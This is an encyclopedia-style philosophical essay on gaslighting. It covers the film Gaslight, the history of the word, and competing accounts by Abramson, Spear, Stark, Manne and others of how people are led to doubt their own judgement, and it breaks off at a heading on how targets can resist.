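# Gaslighting: how people are led to doubt their own reasoning

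## The film, the word and the basic ideas

Gaslighting is influence that leads, or is apt to lead, a person to distrust her own ability to perceive, remember, reason or judge. The word comes from *Gas Light*, a stage thriller by the British writer Patrick Hamilton that opened in London in December 1938, and from two film versions, Thorold Dickinson's in Britain (1940) and George Cukor's in Hollywood (1944). Psychiatrists and psychoanalysts were the first to take up the word, followed by self-help writers. Philosophers came to it late, with a 2014 essay by Kate Abramson, and they still disagree about what gaslighting is. They are drawn to it partly by the puzzle of how a victim's reasons can stop guiding what she thinks when nobody has refuted them and they are often excellent (she was in the room and saw the lamp go dim).

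### The plot of *Gas Light*

In all three versions, a husband covers up a crime by persuading his wife that she is losing her mind. The couple are Jack and Bella Manningham in the play, Paul and Bella Mallen in the first film, and Gregory Anton and Paula Alquist in the second. The second film, starring Charles Boyer and Ingrid Bergman, is the best known version.

According to the film channel TCM's synopsis of the 1944 version of *Gaslight*, someone strangles Paula's aunt, a famous opera singer, in her London house. Ten years later, in Italy, Paula marries Gregory, a pianist she has known for two weeks. He mentions that he has always dreamed of living in a London square, and she offers to move back into her aunt's house. She does not know that Gregory is the murderer, or that he wants the house because he never found her aunt's jewels. Soon after they arrive, she finds an old letter to her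 aunt from a man named Sergius Bauer. That is Gregory's real name, and he snatches the letter away.

Then things begin to go missing. Gregory gives Paula a brooch and warns her that she might lose it, and it vanishes from her purse. A painting disappears from the parlour wall. Gregory finds it on the staircase, where it has turned up twice before, and tells her that she moved it in a daze. At a concert he whispers that his watch is gone, and Paula finds it in her own purse and breaks down in front of the other guests. She does not remember doing any of this. The philosopher Spear (2019) points out in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* that her lack of any memory helps Gregory, because it only confirms his "suspicion" that her memory is failing. That same night he tells her that the letter from Bauer never existed, that her mother died insane, and that two doctors are coming to examine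 her. By then she has hardly anyone else to ask. Even in the first months of the marriage, she did not go out or have visitors.

Gregory stages the incidents with the brooch and the watch, but the dimming of the lamps is a by-product of his search for something else. Each evening he leaves the house, slips into an empty building nearby, crosses the roof and searches his own attic. When he lights the gas there, the flames in Paula's bedroom sink, and she hears footsteps overhead. He needs only to tell her that she imagines it. Paula reasons rather well about the lamps. She asks the cook, Elizabeth, whether she has turned on the gas downstairs, because the flames dropped as if someone had lit another lamp. Elizabeth is not part of any plot. She is hard of hearing, knows that the attic is boarded up and believes what she tells Paula. "You know, ma'am, you just imagine things," she replies in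 the account of the scene in Filmsite's *Gaslight (1944)*.

Brian Cameron, a Scotland Yard detective, rescues Paula. He sees the lamps dim, hears the steps and works out who is in the attic. He and Paula find the letter in Gregory's desk, and she says, "I was right." But her recovery is shaky. When Gregory comes home and Elizabeth denies that any man has called, Paula starts to doubt herself again, until Cameron walks in and arrests Gregory.

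### The word

Nobody in the play or the films says "gaslighting", and the earliest known use of the word dates from 1961. Psychiatrists at first used it narrowly, for a plot to get a person into a mental hospital. In 1969 Barton and Whitehead described three such plots. One wife tried to pass her husband off as violent so that she could leave with her lover. Another wanted her husband's pub and claimed he was an alcoholic. The manager of a retirement home gave a resident laxatives before referring her to hospital for dementia and incontinence. Plots like these have to convince a doctor, so the pub owner's wife could have succeeded without making him doubt himself.

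In 1981 the psychoanalysts Victor Calef and Edward Weinshel turned attention to the victim's own mind, asking how she comes to take in as her own what someone else projects onto her. The psychologist Robin Stern brought the idea to a general public with *The Gaslight Effect* (2007), a self-help book based on her practice. She describes a relationship between a gaslighter who needs to be right and a partner who idealises him and wants his approval. Political commentators later took up the idea.

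Merriam-Webster made "gaslighting" its word of the year in 2022. Lookups had risen 1,740 percent from the year before, and Italie (2022), in *'Gaslighting' is Merriam-Webster's 2022 word of the year*, noted that no single event explained the interest. People were using the word in many contexts. Smithsonian Magazine's *'Gaslighting' Is Merriam-Webster's Word of the Year* mentions long Covid patients who spoke of "medical gaslighting" when doctors dismissed their symptoms, and Congresswoman Carolyn Maloney, who accused oil companies of gaslighting the public.

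Merriam-Webster has two definitions of gaslighting. The longer one, which the philosopher Kirk-Giannini quotes in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, describes psychological manipulation, usually over an extended period, that causes a victim to question her own thoughts, perceptions or memories. The shorter one, quoted in Newshub's *'Gaslighting' is Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2022* (2022), is "the act or practice of grossly misleading someone especially for one's own advantage". A dealer who commits fraud by selling a fake Rolex is gaslighting his customer under the shorter definition, but not under the longer one, because the customer still trusts his own eyes.

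Stern herself has complained that people now use the word for anyone who insists on a point or tries to persuade them. Some therapists fear that this makes the original kind of abuse harder to recognize.

### One exchange, told four ways

Nora says to her husband, Dan, "On Sunday you told me you'd pay the rent this week." Suppose he did say it and has not paid.

Dan might answer that he paid this morning, which is a lie about the world. If Nora believes him, she is wrong about the rent, but she still trusts her memory of Sunday as much as before, and she can correct the mistake by checking the bank account. Or he might call her a nag. The insult may hurt her and may end the conversation, but it gives her no reason to think she has misremembered anything.

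In a different version of the case, Dan really did say he would pay after payday. He tells Nora so and shows her the message he sent that evening. She gives up a belief by reading the message and recalling what happened, so this kind of honest correction relies on the same abilities that gaslighting damages.

In the original example, Dan remembers Sunday perfectly well. He says gently, "I never said that. You've been mixing things up for weeks, and it worries me." This changes the subject from the rent to Nora. If she accepts what he says, she loses her belief about Sunday and some confidence in her other memories, including any she might use to check up on him. His tone is kinder than when he called her a nag, but the damage could be far worse.

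Gaslighting is not always easy to separate from lies and insults. Lies are tools of gaslighting, as with Gregory's watch, and an insult such as "you never get anything straight" can wear down a person's trust in herself if she hears it every day. Repetition also matters more generally. *Post-truth Politics and Collective Gaslighting* describes gaslighting as a process of steady undermining, so by that description Dan's one remark is at most a beginning. A harder case is the daughter who tells her father, truthfully and with love, that his memory is going. She too leads someone to distrust his own mind, but hardly anyone would call her a gaslighter, so a theory of gaslighting needs a further condition that excludes her.

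### Trust in oneself and in others

Dan attacks Nora's epistemic self-trust, which is her default reliance on her own perception, memory and reasoning ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and belief). A woman who remembers switching off the oven drives on to work without first demanding proof that her memory is sound. Even if she tested her memory, she would have to rely on it to remember the result. Nobody can check all her faculties at once without using some of them. People ordinarily don't need to, and self-trust is so basic a habit that most people never notice it until someone challenges it.

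They also rely on other people. A person has epistemic authority on a matter when others have, or think they have, good reason to accept that person's word on it. A pharmacist has it about doses, and a sister who was at the wedding has it about who cried during the speeches. An impostor in a white coat also has it if his patients believe he is a doctor. Gregory has this authority with Paula because she loves him, he seems calm and concerned, and he talks about her health as if he had studied it. Spear argues that a gaslighter always claims some authority of this kind, even when he merely snaps "that's crazy", because anyone who tells a person that she fails to see a situation correctly tacitly claims to see it somewhat better.

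### Evidence about the lamp and evidence about Paula

Four friends split a restaurant bill, and Ana works out in her head that each owes 43 dollars. The figures on the bill are her first-order evidence, which is evidence about the matter in question. Then a friend reminds her that she has been awake for thirty hours. This is higher-order evidence, which concerns how well she has judged the figures and has no bearing on what the dinner cost.

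The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a more dramatic case. Aisha is flying a small plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her gauges and maps support the answer that she does to degree 0.99, and she reasons correctly to that answer. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs a person's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get them right only half the time. Some philosophers say that she must now become much less confident, since it would be reckless to head out over the Pacific. Others reply that her oxygen supply has no bearing on how much fuel she has.

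Those who think that Aisha should lose confidence treat the news about her altitude as a defeater, a new consideration that takes away a belief's justification. In an ordinary case, a man sees a wall that looks red and believes that it is red, until he learns that a red lamp is shining on it. He can still say that looking red is generally a good sign of being red, and that he responded to it sensibly. But if Aisha takes the altitude seriously, she has to wonder whether the gauges ever supported her answer and whether she read them properly.

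Higher-order evidence has two other features that matter in Paula's case. First, it can cast doubt on beliefs regardless of their subject. The red lamp casts doubt only on the belief that the wall is red, but hypoxia would cast doubt on any sum Aisha did at altitude, and a failing memory casts doubt on what Paula believes about the brooch, the painting and the letter. Second, it applies to a particular person. Someone reading the same gauges on the ground would have no reason to worry. Cameron looks at the same lamps as Paula and believes his eyes, because nobody has spent months telling him that he is ill.

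Gregory uses ordinary objects to manufacture higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable Paula's own thinking is. An empty purse is first-order evidence that the brooch isn't in it. Because Paula is certain she put the brooch there, the empty purse is also evidence that her memory is unreliable.

### Attempt and success

"To gaslight" can mean either trying to make someone doubt her own judgement or succeeding in doing so. Merriam-Webster's longer definition covers only success, since the manipulation has to cause the victim to question herself. Spear applies the word to Gregory's attempt to convince Paula that she should not trust herself, and the philosopher Cynthia Stark counts manipulative behaviour as gaslighting whether or not it works. Stern says that someone can try to gaslight you, but that it cannot happen unless you allow it, and she concludes that the victim holds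 the key to her own prison. That conclusion is hard to apply to Paula, because Gregory has cut her off from almost everyone who could contradict him.

A target is a person on the receiving end of such influence, and a victim is a target who has come to doubt herself. (Spear calls the victim "she" and the gaslighter "he" to keep the pronouns straight, and leaves the question of who gaslights whom to empirical research.) If Nora tells Dan that she remembers Sunday clearly, she is a target but not a victim, and he has still done something wrong. Gaslighting can also succeed by degrees. Paula protests her innocence over the painting, but by the night of the concert she believes that she is mad.

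### Where the accounts divide

There are four main views of what gaslighting is. Abramson holds that the gaslighter sets out to destroy another person's standing to disagree with him, and that he gets her assent through manipulative threats, open or veiled. Spear thinks this leaves out something essential, the victim's trust in the gaslighter's judgment, which he exploits to make her distrust her own. Kirk-Giannini defines gaslighting by the choice the target faces, whether or not anyone is manipulating her. She must either believe the other person and conclude that something is very wrong with her mind, or disbelieve him and damage their relationship. On this view, even someone as honest as Elizabeth might gaslight. Sociologists such as Paige Sweet argue that inequality, above all between men and women, gives one person's denials their force against another's experience.

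These views differ on three questions. The first is how self-doubt keeps a person from using good reasons that she still has. Fear of losing a husband would do this quite differently from a sincere belief that one's memory is failing. The second is whether a victim who defers is making any mistake at all, given the evidence she has. The third, which psychologists can answer, is whether intention, trust and unequal power play the roles in real relationships that the theories give them.

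## Gaslighting as an attack on a person's standing to disagree

When Nora reminds Dan of what he said on Sunday, she contradicts him and expects an answer. She has standing to disagree, which means that he must either answer her objection or concede it, whether or not she turns out to be right. Kate Abramson, a philosopher at Indiana University, thinks that gaslighters attack this standing. She set out the view in her 2014 essay *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting* and developed it in her book *On Gaslighting* (2024). On Abramson's account, Dan could lie to get out of the argument about the rent without gaslighting Nora, but he would be gaslighting her if he tried to make her unable to contradict him.

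### What the gaslighter wants

Many people ignore evidence they dislike, but the gaslighter differs from them in his "inability to tolerate even the possibility of challenge", according to Abramson, whom Kate Manne (2023) quotes in *Moral Gaslighting*. He feels this about particular people, such as a wife or a close friend. Winning one argument with her doesn't help him much, because she may start another. So he attacks her independent judgement until "she has nowhere left to stand from which to disagree", in the words of the 2014 essay that Spear quotes.

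Gaslighting is defined by its method as well as its aim. Murder would also end disagreement, as Abramson admits, but nobody would call it gaslighting. Her book defines gaslighting as emotional manipulation in which someone tries, consciously or not, to make another person feel that her reactions, perceptions, memories or beliefs are so groundless as to be "crazy". The gaslighter also wants her to feel that she "isn't capable of forming apt beliefs", a phrase from the definition quoted in *On Gaslighting*, Publishers Weekly's review of the book. And he tries to make this true of her. "Crazy" here is everyday shorthand for losing the ability to deal with the world in a sensible and healthy way. Victims often become clinically depressed, but Abramson does not think gaslighters aim to cause depression.

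Gaslighting differs from brainwashing, which replaces a person's beliefs with new ones. When Gregory blames Paula for the missing painting, she insists that she didn't touch it. He sends her to her room, and she collapses in tears, unsure whether she is losing her mind. Yet she isn't convinced that she moved the picture. Abramson points out that Paula would change her belief if she could, since that would at least stop her feeling mad. She is trapped partly because she can't see what Gregory claims is obvious.

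Bringing someone to this point takes time. Abramson imagines losing her temper with a man who has just stepped on her foot for the fiftieth time. A bystander who saw only the last time tells her she is overreacting. The bystander is wrong, but he isn't gaslighting her, and she can correct him by mentioning the other forty-nine.

### Demands backed by threats

A conversation in the 1952 film *Pat and Mike* is central to Abramson's analysis. Pat wants a career as a golfer, but her fiancé, Collier, would rather she gave it up to marry him and run a household. She has just lost a close tournament, partly because of his discouraging manner, though neither mentions this. Collier suggests bringing the wedding forward, since she has surely worked long enough. He asks who she is trying to beat, anyway. Pat says she is trying to beat herself, and he replies, with a doubtful look, that she is just the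 kid to do it.

Pat asks Collier whether he thinks of her as "just the little woman". He says he does, and squeezes her shoulders as if she were a small child. She tells him she feels like a flop he is rescuing, and that perhaps they should wait until she feels less of a nobody. He asks her to let him take charge. When she answers that she has to be in charge of herself, he wonders what good that is. She says she needs time to think it over. Collier says, "Well, just make sure you don't think it under," and opens his newspaper.

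In Abramson's reading, Collier demands that Pat accept that she isn't seeing the situation properly, or needn't try to, because he can see it for both of them. He does this without denying any event or telling her that she is mad, and he says hardly anything that evidence could refute. Abramson also finds that he gives her a motive to comply, the veiled threat that she may lose him if she thinks otherwise. The newspaper gives her a small sense of what losing him would be like. This kind of threat depends on the target having something to lose. Pat loves Collier, and another target might depend on the gaslighter for money or for her place among friends.

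Abramson reads typical gaslighting remarks, such as "that's crazy" and "don't be paranoid", in the same way. She thinks they work as orders, though they sound like opinions or advice. If the target replies with evidence, the gaslighter extends the attack to her motives and general abilities instead of examining the evidence, and if she still persists, he threatens her. Someone who expects to be believed, such as a person giving directions, has no need to attack or threaten a listener who checks what he says.

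In Abramson's view, the gaslighter is trying to create a situation in which his target has no credibility left to assess. Abramson denies that he is mainly claiming to know better or asking anyone to take his word for something. She also doubts that the main trouble is that he gives his target too little credibility. Spear objects that threats alone don't explain why a victim comes to believe she is incompetent rather than just keeping quiet.

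Gregory is an awkward case for Abramson, because he goes to great trouble over evidence, and Paula's self-doubt grows as it piles up. Carla Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, explains this while keeping most of Abramson's idea. People in an honest argument produce evidence to find out who is right, but Gregory produces it so that Paula will stop thinking she has an equal say. He relies on her being reasonable, since a woman who didn't care about evidence wouldn't be troubled by an empty purse. Each apparent failure also gives her a practical reason to defer to him, because someone who loses brooches and steals watches needs looking after. He presents his control over her as protection, and she reasons her way into accepting it. Bagnoli calls this rational acquiescence, and it fits Gregory's case better than an account based on demands and threats.

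### Blaming the person who complains

Cynthia Stark's *Gaslighting, Misogyny, and Psychological Oppression* (2019) describes a more everyday case. Norm is always late to meet his close friend Robin, and she tells him this is disrespectful. Norm, who is anxious to be in the right, denies it and says she is too sensitive. This happens repeatedly, and when Robin persists, he tells her she really has a problem with time. Eventually she starts to wonder whether she is too inflexible and whether she has any business complaining.

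Norm uses two tactics, which Stark calls sidestepping and displacing. He sidesteps the evidence by immediately defending himself instead of explaining why he was late or trying to find out how often it happens. Other people sidestep by ridiculing the complaint, calling the person who made it a hypocrite or changing the subject. Norm displaces by attributing the complaint to a defect in Robin, when the obvious explanation is that he was late. On Stark's definition, a gaslighter manipulates someone in these two ways to make her suppress or doubt judgements she could justify.

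Robin can use Stark's definition to answer Norm, who might protest that they simply disagree and she can't bear it. Norm is gaslighting her only if her judgement is justifiable and his is not. If she complained that his loafers were disrespectful, he could dismiss the complaint without gaslighting her. If a bug in his calendar recorded their meetings as later than they had agreed, he would be late but have good reason to think he was on time, so he wouldn't be gaslighting her by saying he was.

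Stark considers two harder cases. In one, Robin is unusually touchy about time, and Norm knows it. He can still gaslight her by bringing it up, because anyone would have grounds to complain about his lateness and he is using a true remark about her as an excuse. In the other, Norm tells Robin that his calendar supports him, and when she remains sceptical he adds that she is neurotic and has pent-up anger towards men. Stark says this is objectionable but isn't gaslighting, because Norm has given her good reasons. That seems too generous to Norm, since his reasons concern only whether he was late, and the remark about her anger could teach Robin to distrust every complaint she makes about a man.

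Stark separates this manipulative gaslighting from what she calls epistemic gaslighting, a form of testimonial injustice (giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice). For example, a woman might dismiss a trans colleague's complaint about being called by the wrong pronoun because she thinks trans women are overemotional. She isn't trying to achieve anything by her disbelief, and she wrongs her colleague mainly as a knower. In manipulative gaslighting, by contrast, Norm may think Robin perfectly credible, but he wants her to be mistaken, and he damages both her confidence in what she knows and her confidence that she is his moral equal.

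The two kinds also depend on different sorts of power. In epistemic gaslighting, the hearer belongs to a group with more social power than the speaker's. In manipulative gaslighting, the manipulator needs leverage, meaning that his target has to care what he thinks. Social power often gives him this leverage, as when a woman depends on men's approval. Stark wants the notion of manipulative gaslighting because she thinks the routine disbelief of women who report harm by men is meant to discourage such reports. A prejudice that nobody is aware of can also discourage them, but only unintentionally.

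### Guilt as a threat

Robin ends up doubting her character at least as much as her memory. Manne thinks most writers on gaslighting have overlooked this moral side. In the play, Bella's husband tells her she is feeble and unstable, but he also accuses her of stealing household objects and, most painfully, of hurting the pet dog she loves. Manne calls it moral gaslighting when victims are made to feel that they are bad people rather than that they are losing their minds.

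Her main example is the real case of Debra Newell, who married a con man called John Meehan. The *Los Angeles Times* journalist Christopher Goffard told Newell's story in the podcast *Dirty John*. Newell found arrest warrants and prison records and moved out while Meehan was in hospital. When she later visited him and asked why he had done it, he said that he had been set up, that he had lied only because he was afraid of losing her, and that her forgiving nature had made him a better person. She took him back. Without calling her irrational, Meehan had offered her a choice between being a loving wife who believed him and a cold one who broke her marriage vows while he lay ill.

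Manne defines gaslighting as making someone feel fundamentally defective, morally or rationally, for having a mental state she is entitled to. That state can be a belief or an emotion. In the television series *Succession*, Logan Roy tells his mistreated children that everything he has done was for them. They know what he did, but he is trying to make them ashamed of resenting it.

Manne suspects guilt often works better than accusations of madness. Most people are fairly sure of their sanity, but a conscientious person already worries that she may be too suspicious or unforgiving. One woman told Manne about a partner who had given up drinking and then relapsed. When she noticed his slurred speech, he blamed past trauma and said if she didn't trust him, he really would relapse. She believed she did tend to be too suspicious, so for months she doubted what she saw.

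This helps answer Spear's objection that threats produce silence instead of belief. A threat to cut off someone's money gives her a reason to say she was wrong, but no reason to think so. The threat of being an unfair person can also give her a reason to think so, because unfairness is a way of judging badly. If the woman's suspicion comes from a flaw in her character, she has some reason to distrust it. Manne notes that an insult about someone's looks wouldn't normally have this effect, since nobody thinks being ugly makes a belief false.

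Abramson described a case of this kind in 2014. A senior male academic slaps a junior woman on the bottom as she stands at the department's front desk, and she reports it to another senior colleague. He tells her to have some sympathy, because the man is old and it isn't a big deal. A third colleague tells her not to be so sensitive. Both colleagues challenge her right to object, though neither disputes what happened.

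### What the victim loses

According to Bagnoli, the victim gives in because she loses her self-respect, meaning her awareness that she is entitled to make claims on others as their equal. This is different from confidence. A chemist who doubts her result and asks a colleague to repeat the experiment has less confidence in it, but she still expects people to listen to her. Bagnoli thinks such self-doubt is often a sign of respect for other people. Paula starts out as Gregory's equal and disputes his accusations. She comes to treat him as the one person whose claims count only after he has contradicted her many times and exposed her in front of friends.

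Andrea Daventry gives a related account in *Seeing Oneself as a Source of Reasons*, in which a gaslit person comes to believe, falsely, that she isn't a source of reasons in some area of life. Usually, if a woman remembers putting a brooch in her purse, that gives her a reason to think it is there, and if she doesn't want a colleague to touch her, that gives him a reason not to. Paula stops treating her memory as a reason for belief, and the junior academic stops treating her own wishes and discomfort as reasons for anyone to do anything.

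Daventry uses this to explain why gaslighting reduces a person's autonomy, her ability to guide her own life. The philosopher Paul Benson had argued that victims lose free agency because they no longer feel competent to answer for their conduct. Daventry replies that many victims feel too answerable. Paula accepts the blame for stealing the watch, and the academic decides that she owes the old man sympathy. But they don't feel that their own perceptions and feelings count. A person who can be moved only by someone else's reasons isn't guiding herself, however hard she tries to do the right thing.

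People can lose this sense without being gaslit by someone like Gregory. Daventry retells the story of Jane Mickelson from the podcast *Hidden Brain*. As a student, Mickelson visited an acquaintance who said he was taking her to a fraternity party. The party was actually a reception for their own wedding, which he had made up. She played along all weekend and even attended his graduation as his wife, because she had learned, growing up with a volatile father and stepmother, that other people's comfort mattered more than hers. Daventry says Mickelson was not a victim of gaslighting, but concludes that an oppressive upbringing can undermine autonomy in the same way.

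This last claim is hard to reconcile with Daventry's definition. Mickelson's parents made her falsely believe that her wishes gave nobody a reason to do anything, which is all the definition requires. Abramson can explain the difference because she requires that the gaslighter aim to destroy the victim's standing to disagree. If the parents merely wanted peace in the house, they did their daughter great harm without having that aim.

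### The people around the victim

Gregory could hardly have succeeded if everyone else in the house had taken Paula's side. Nancy, the housemaid, believes his story about his wife's madness and treats her with hostility, which Paula takes as further proof that something is wrong with her. Bagnoli allows that Nancy isn't quite an accomplice, since Gregory may have deceived her too, but thinks bystanders share moral responsibility when their indifference or contempt supports the gaslighter's story. The junior academic's colleagues go further by talking her out of her complaint, while the man who slapped her says nothing himself in the example.

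The gaslighter wants others to put his target's protests down to paranoia or oversensitivity, as Abramson writes in a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *I suppose I must have*. If they do, she can go on talking, but nobody will take what she says as a protest. He can get a similar result by isolating her, since an outsider with different standards might help her correct her picture of herself. Bagnoli concludes from this that a friend or neighbour can give the victim back some of the standing she has lost, as well as comfort her, by treating her complaint as one that deserves an answer.

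### The case for Abramson's view

The best argument for Abramson's view is that it explains how gaslighters behave when they meet resistance. If Norm only wanted Robin to believe that he was on time last Tuesday, he would have little reason to talk about her character, and apologising would be easier than arguing for months. If he can't bear her being in a position to criticise him, it makes sense that he attacks her instead of the complaint, and that he does it again the next time. The same reasoning applies to Collier's newspaper. A man who was only worried about Pat's exhaustion would be glad that she was going to think things over.

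Abramson can also explain why gaslighting is a graver wrong than most lies. A person who discovers a lie can confront the liar, but gaslighting damages the judgement she would need to do so. *Gaslighting*, a University at Buffalo teaching module on the 2014 essay, mentions that Abramson finds much in common between the harms of gaslighting and those of torture. Manne's description of victims as witnesses against themselves suggests a reason for the comparison. The victim helps the gaslighter undermine her, often through her own conscientiousness.

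Abramson also argues that gaslighting does real damage beyond giving the victim a false opinion of herself. To make decisions under uncertainty, a person has to treat her beliefs as a fair starting point until she has reason to doubt them. Someone who seriously doubts all her reactions can't do this, so Abramson thinks it makes little sense to describe her as a perfectly healthy thinker who merely believes she is mad. Depression often follows, and Abramson calls it the victim's last form of resistance, because she can at least still mourn what has happened to her.

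### Gaslighters who don't know what they are doing

Abramson calls Gregory a caricature. Real gaslighters seldom have anything like jewels to gain or a plan to put someone in an asylum, and they often don't realize that they are trying to drive anyone mad. Collier probably thinks he is being kind. This seems to be a problem for a theory that defines gaslighting by the gaslighter's aims.

She answers that people can act intentionally without being conscious of their aim. A husband who picks a quarrel before every visit from his wife's friends may be trying to keep them away, and may sincerely deny it. Stark agrees that a manipulator always has an aim but may be unaware of it, and Bagnoli adds that some gaslighters convince themselves that they are acting for the victim's good. Other people can sometimes work out what such a man wants by noticing what satisfies him. If Dan lets the matter drop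 as soon as Nora finds his message, he was probably just confused about Sunday. If he answers that she is always hunting for evidence against him, confusion about Sunday does not explain his reply.

However, a smaller aim would explain much of this behaviour equally well. Norm wants to avoid being in the wrong about his lateness. The man who relapsed was ashamed and wanted to hide his drinking, and nothing suggests he wanted his partner to lose her judgement about anything else. Manne argues that even a domineering gaslighter has reason to stop short of destroying his victim's mind, since he needs somebody to win against.

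Abramson had noticed a version of this problem when discussing Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir. Undermining de Beauvoir's confidence in her philosophical ability might leave her in awe of Sartre, but if she came to doubt that she could think at all, she wouldn't have enough judgement left to be in awe of him. Abramson concludes that gaslighters have conflicting desires. Manne thinks their desires can be consistent, because they can want an opponent who seems able to challenge them but no longer can.

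Abramson defends the claim that gaslighters aim to destroy a person's independent judgement by pointing to what everyday cases look like after years, but long-term effects are weak evidence of what anyone wanted. Robin could lose nearly all her confidence through hundreds of evasions even if Norm wanted only to escape blame each day. That aim fits Gregory, and perhaps a man who does the same thing whatever the subject. For Norm and the drinker, the evidence supports a narrower aim, to make one kind of challenge impossible.

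Some writers go further than narrowing the gaslighter's aim. They drop the aim from the definition and count any unwarranted doubt of another person's word as gaslighting. Abramson has two good replies. First, strangers on the internet constantly doubt what women philosophers report about sexism in their field, and this has annoyed her without making her trust her own mind any less. Second, English already has words for dismissing people, and the new word was useful because it named the attempt to get a person to dismiss herself.

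These replies don't settle whether people are gaslighting when they cause serious self-doubt with no such aim, conscious or unconscious. In one of Manne's examples, a family forgot that a son had broken his arm and teased him out of believing it had happened. The same question arises if the daughter who tells her father that his memory is going is mistaken, say because a clinic mixed up two patients' test results. Abramson would say that she isn't gaslighting him, since she isn't trying to silence him. Stark would agree, because the daughter has good evidence for what she says. By Manne's and Daventry's definitions, she may well be gaslighting him, even though she loves him.

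## Gaslighting as the abuse of trust in someone's judgment

If a stranger on a train told Nora that she had been mixing things up for weeks, she would probably dismiss it. When Dan says it, she worries, because she is used to relying on what he tells her. Andrew Spear, a philosopher at Grand Valley State University, thinks all gaslighting depends on this kind of trust. If a woman seriously doubted her husband's judgment, he might still frighten her into doing what he wanted, but he couldn't change her opinion of herself.

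Spear agrees with Abramson that the gaslighter wants to destroy his target's standing to disagree with him. But a man could do that by ruining his wife's credibility with everyone they know, whereas a gaslighter wants his target to believe she is incompetent and so agree with him. Spear's definition therefore also requires that the gaslighter use manipulation, fabrication and deception, and that he rely on the victim's trust in him, either as an authority or as a peer (someone about as well informed and as good at judging as she is).

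### How it works

Paula already trusts Gregory when he first mentions her memory. She loves him, and as far as she knows, he has never lied to her.

Next he supplies evidence against her. Gregory makes most of his up, but Spear also allows for gaslighters who select from real evidence. Everyone forgets appointments and misplaces keys. If Dan brought up each of Nora's real lapses and never mentioned anything she got right, she could come to believe her memory was worse than it is.

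The victim then moves from admitting particular lapses, such as losing a brooch, to distrusting their memory in general. *The Role of Assurance in Judgment and Memory* (Hinchman, 2020) highlights the moment when Gregory asks Paula whether she doesn't even remember something. She says that of course she does, and then adds, "I am beginning not to trust my memory at all."

Finally, the gaslighter uses her belief that she can't judge to argue for other claims. He usually has a particular claim he wants her to accept, for instance that she took down a painting or, in Pat's case, that she should give up golf and get married. Suppose that after a year of this, Nora and Dan disagree about whether she agreed to lend his brother money. Dan no longer has to produce a message or a witness. He can say, "You know what your memory is like," and she will believe that her memory is at fault. If she gives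 way, she adds the loan to the things she believes she has forgotten.

### A disagreement about her own competence

Ana and her friend Ben each work out how to split a restaurant bill evenly. She gets 43 dollars per person and he gets 45. If they are equally good at sums and equally alert, this is a peer disagreement. Philosophers called conciliationists think both should now be less sure of their answers. Defenders of the steadfast view think Ana may stay confident if she added up the figures correctly.

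Ben could also try to win by persuading Ana that she isn't his equal, perhaps because she is too tired to do the arithmetic. They would then be disagreeing about Ana rather than the bill. Spear thinks gaslighters try to persuade their victims in this way. Ana can settle a dispute about the bill with the calculator on her phone, but Paula would have to use her memory and her eyes to check what Gregory says about them.

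This circularity doesn't by itself give Paula a reason for doubt, since everyone is in the same position. Spear relies on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who thinks that people who notice the circle should deliberately keep trusting their faculties. But evidence can defeat this trust. Someone whose memories regularly contradicted one another, or whose perceptions kept shifting, would know that something was wrong. Gregory creates this kind of evidence by making Paula's memory of the brooch conflict with what she finds in her purse.

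She has to either stop thinking of her husband as a sincere man with ordinary good judgement or accept that her mind is failing. She may have strong emotional reasons to doubt herself instead of him, but Spear insists that she also faces a real question of evidence, because people do sometimes learn from a friend that they have been forgetting things and may have Alzheimer's disease.

Hinchman illustrates this with two imaginary wives. Donna has short-term memory loss and doesn't realize it, and her husband points out the symptoms out of concern for her. Delilah has the same illness and doesn't realize it either. Her husband tells her about her symptoms to control her for selfish reasons, and he would have told her the same thing if she had been well, faking evidence where necessary. Both women hear the truth, perhaps in the same words. Paula hears something false, but to her it sounds just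 like what Donna hears.

Spear's definition excludes both Donna's husband and the daughter who tells her father that his memory is going, because neither is trying to gain control by deceit. It excludes the daughter even if a clinic has mixed up the test results. Delilah's husband is a harder case because he has a gaslighter's motive and abuses her trust, but leads her to distrust only what she ought to distrust. His wrong seems to lie mainly in how he plans to use her doubt.

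### When it is reasonable to stop trusting oneself

If a sincere warning and a gaslighter's lie can sound the same, a person needs a way to decide when to stop trusting herself. Spear proposes that it is rational for her to accept that her judgement has failed in every area only for epistemic reasons, which are reasons that make a belief more likely to be true. Prudential reasons, which make a belief good for the person to hold whether or not it is true, are not enough. Spear allows that they can make other beliefs rational. A patient may bear an illness better if she believes, against the odds, that she will recover, and an athlete may play better if he overrates himself.

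He argues that every other reason depends on self-trust. Suppose Pat decides to stop trusting her own judgement because she will lose Collier otherwise. To decide this, she has to judge that keeping Collier matters more than trusting herself. Once she believes that her judgement is generally worthless, she can't stand by that decision or any other. She can no longer tell what is good for her, including whether keeping Collier is.

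This argument is strong against giving up one's judgement permanently but weaker against giving it up temporarily. A patient who accepts an anaesthetic has very good prudential reasons to give up her judgement for some hours, though she can expect to get it back. The argument may also prove too much, because even if Pat concluded from excellent evidence that her mind was unreliable, she would have reached that conclusion with the same unreliable mind. Spear acknowledges this paradox in a footnote but doesn't try to resolve it.

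He does describe a case in which a woman should accept that something is wrong. Qualified doctors diagnose her with early Alzheimer's disease, and friends or relatives she trusts confirm it with examples of things she has recently done. It would be arrogant of her to ignore this. Even so, she should doubt herself only as far as the evidence of her illness warrants, because she may be unable to remember this morning and still be a good judge of whether someone is being cruel to her.

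Spear's rule covers only this kind of general distrust. There is nothing wrong with relying on a friend who has better eyesight or is better at mathematics. Spear allows that someone might accept her partner's version of last night's party just to avoid a painful argument, although he suspects that she should only drop the subject, not change her mind. This leaves a gap, because gaslighting often proceeds through such small matters. A woman could give way about the party, then about a phone call, then about a promise, each time to keep the peace, and after some years have no confidence left in her own judgment without ever having faced the large decision that the rule forbids.

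### How a target can resist

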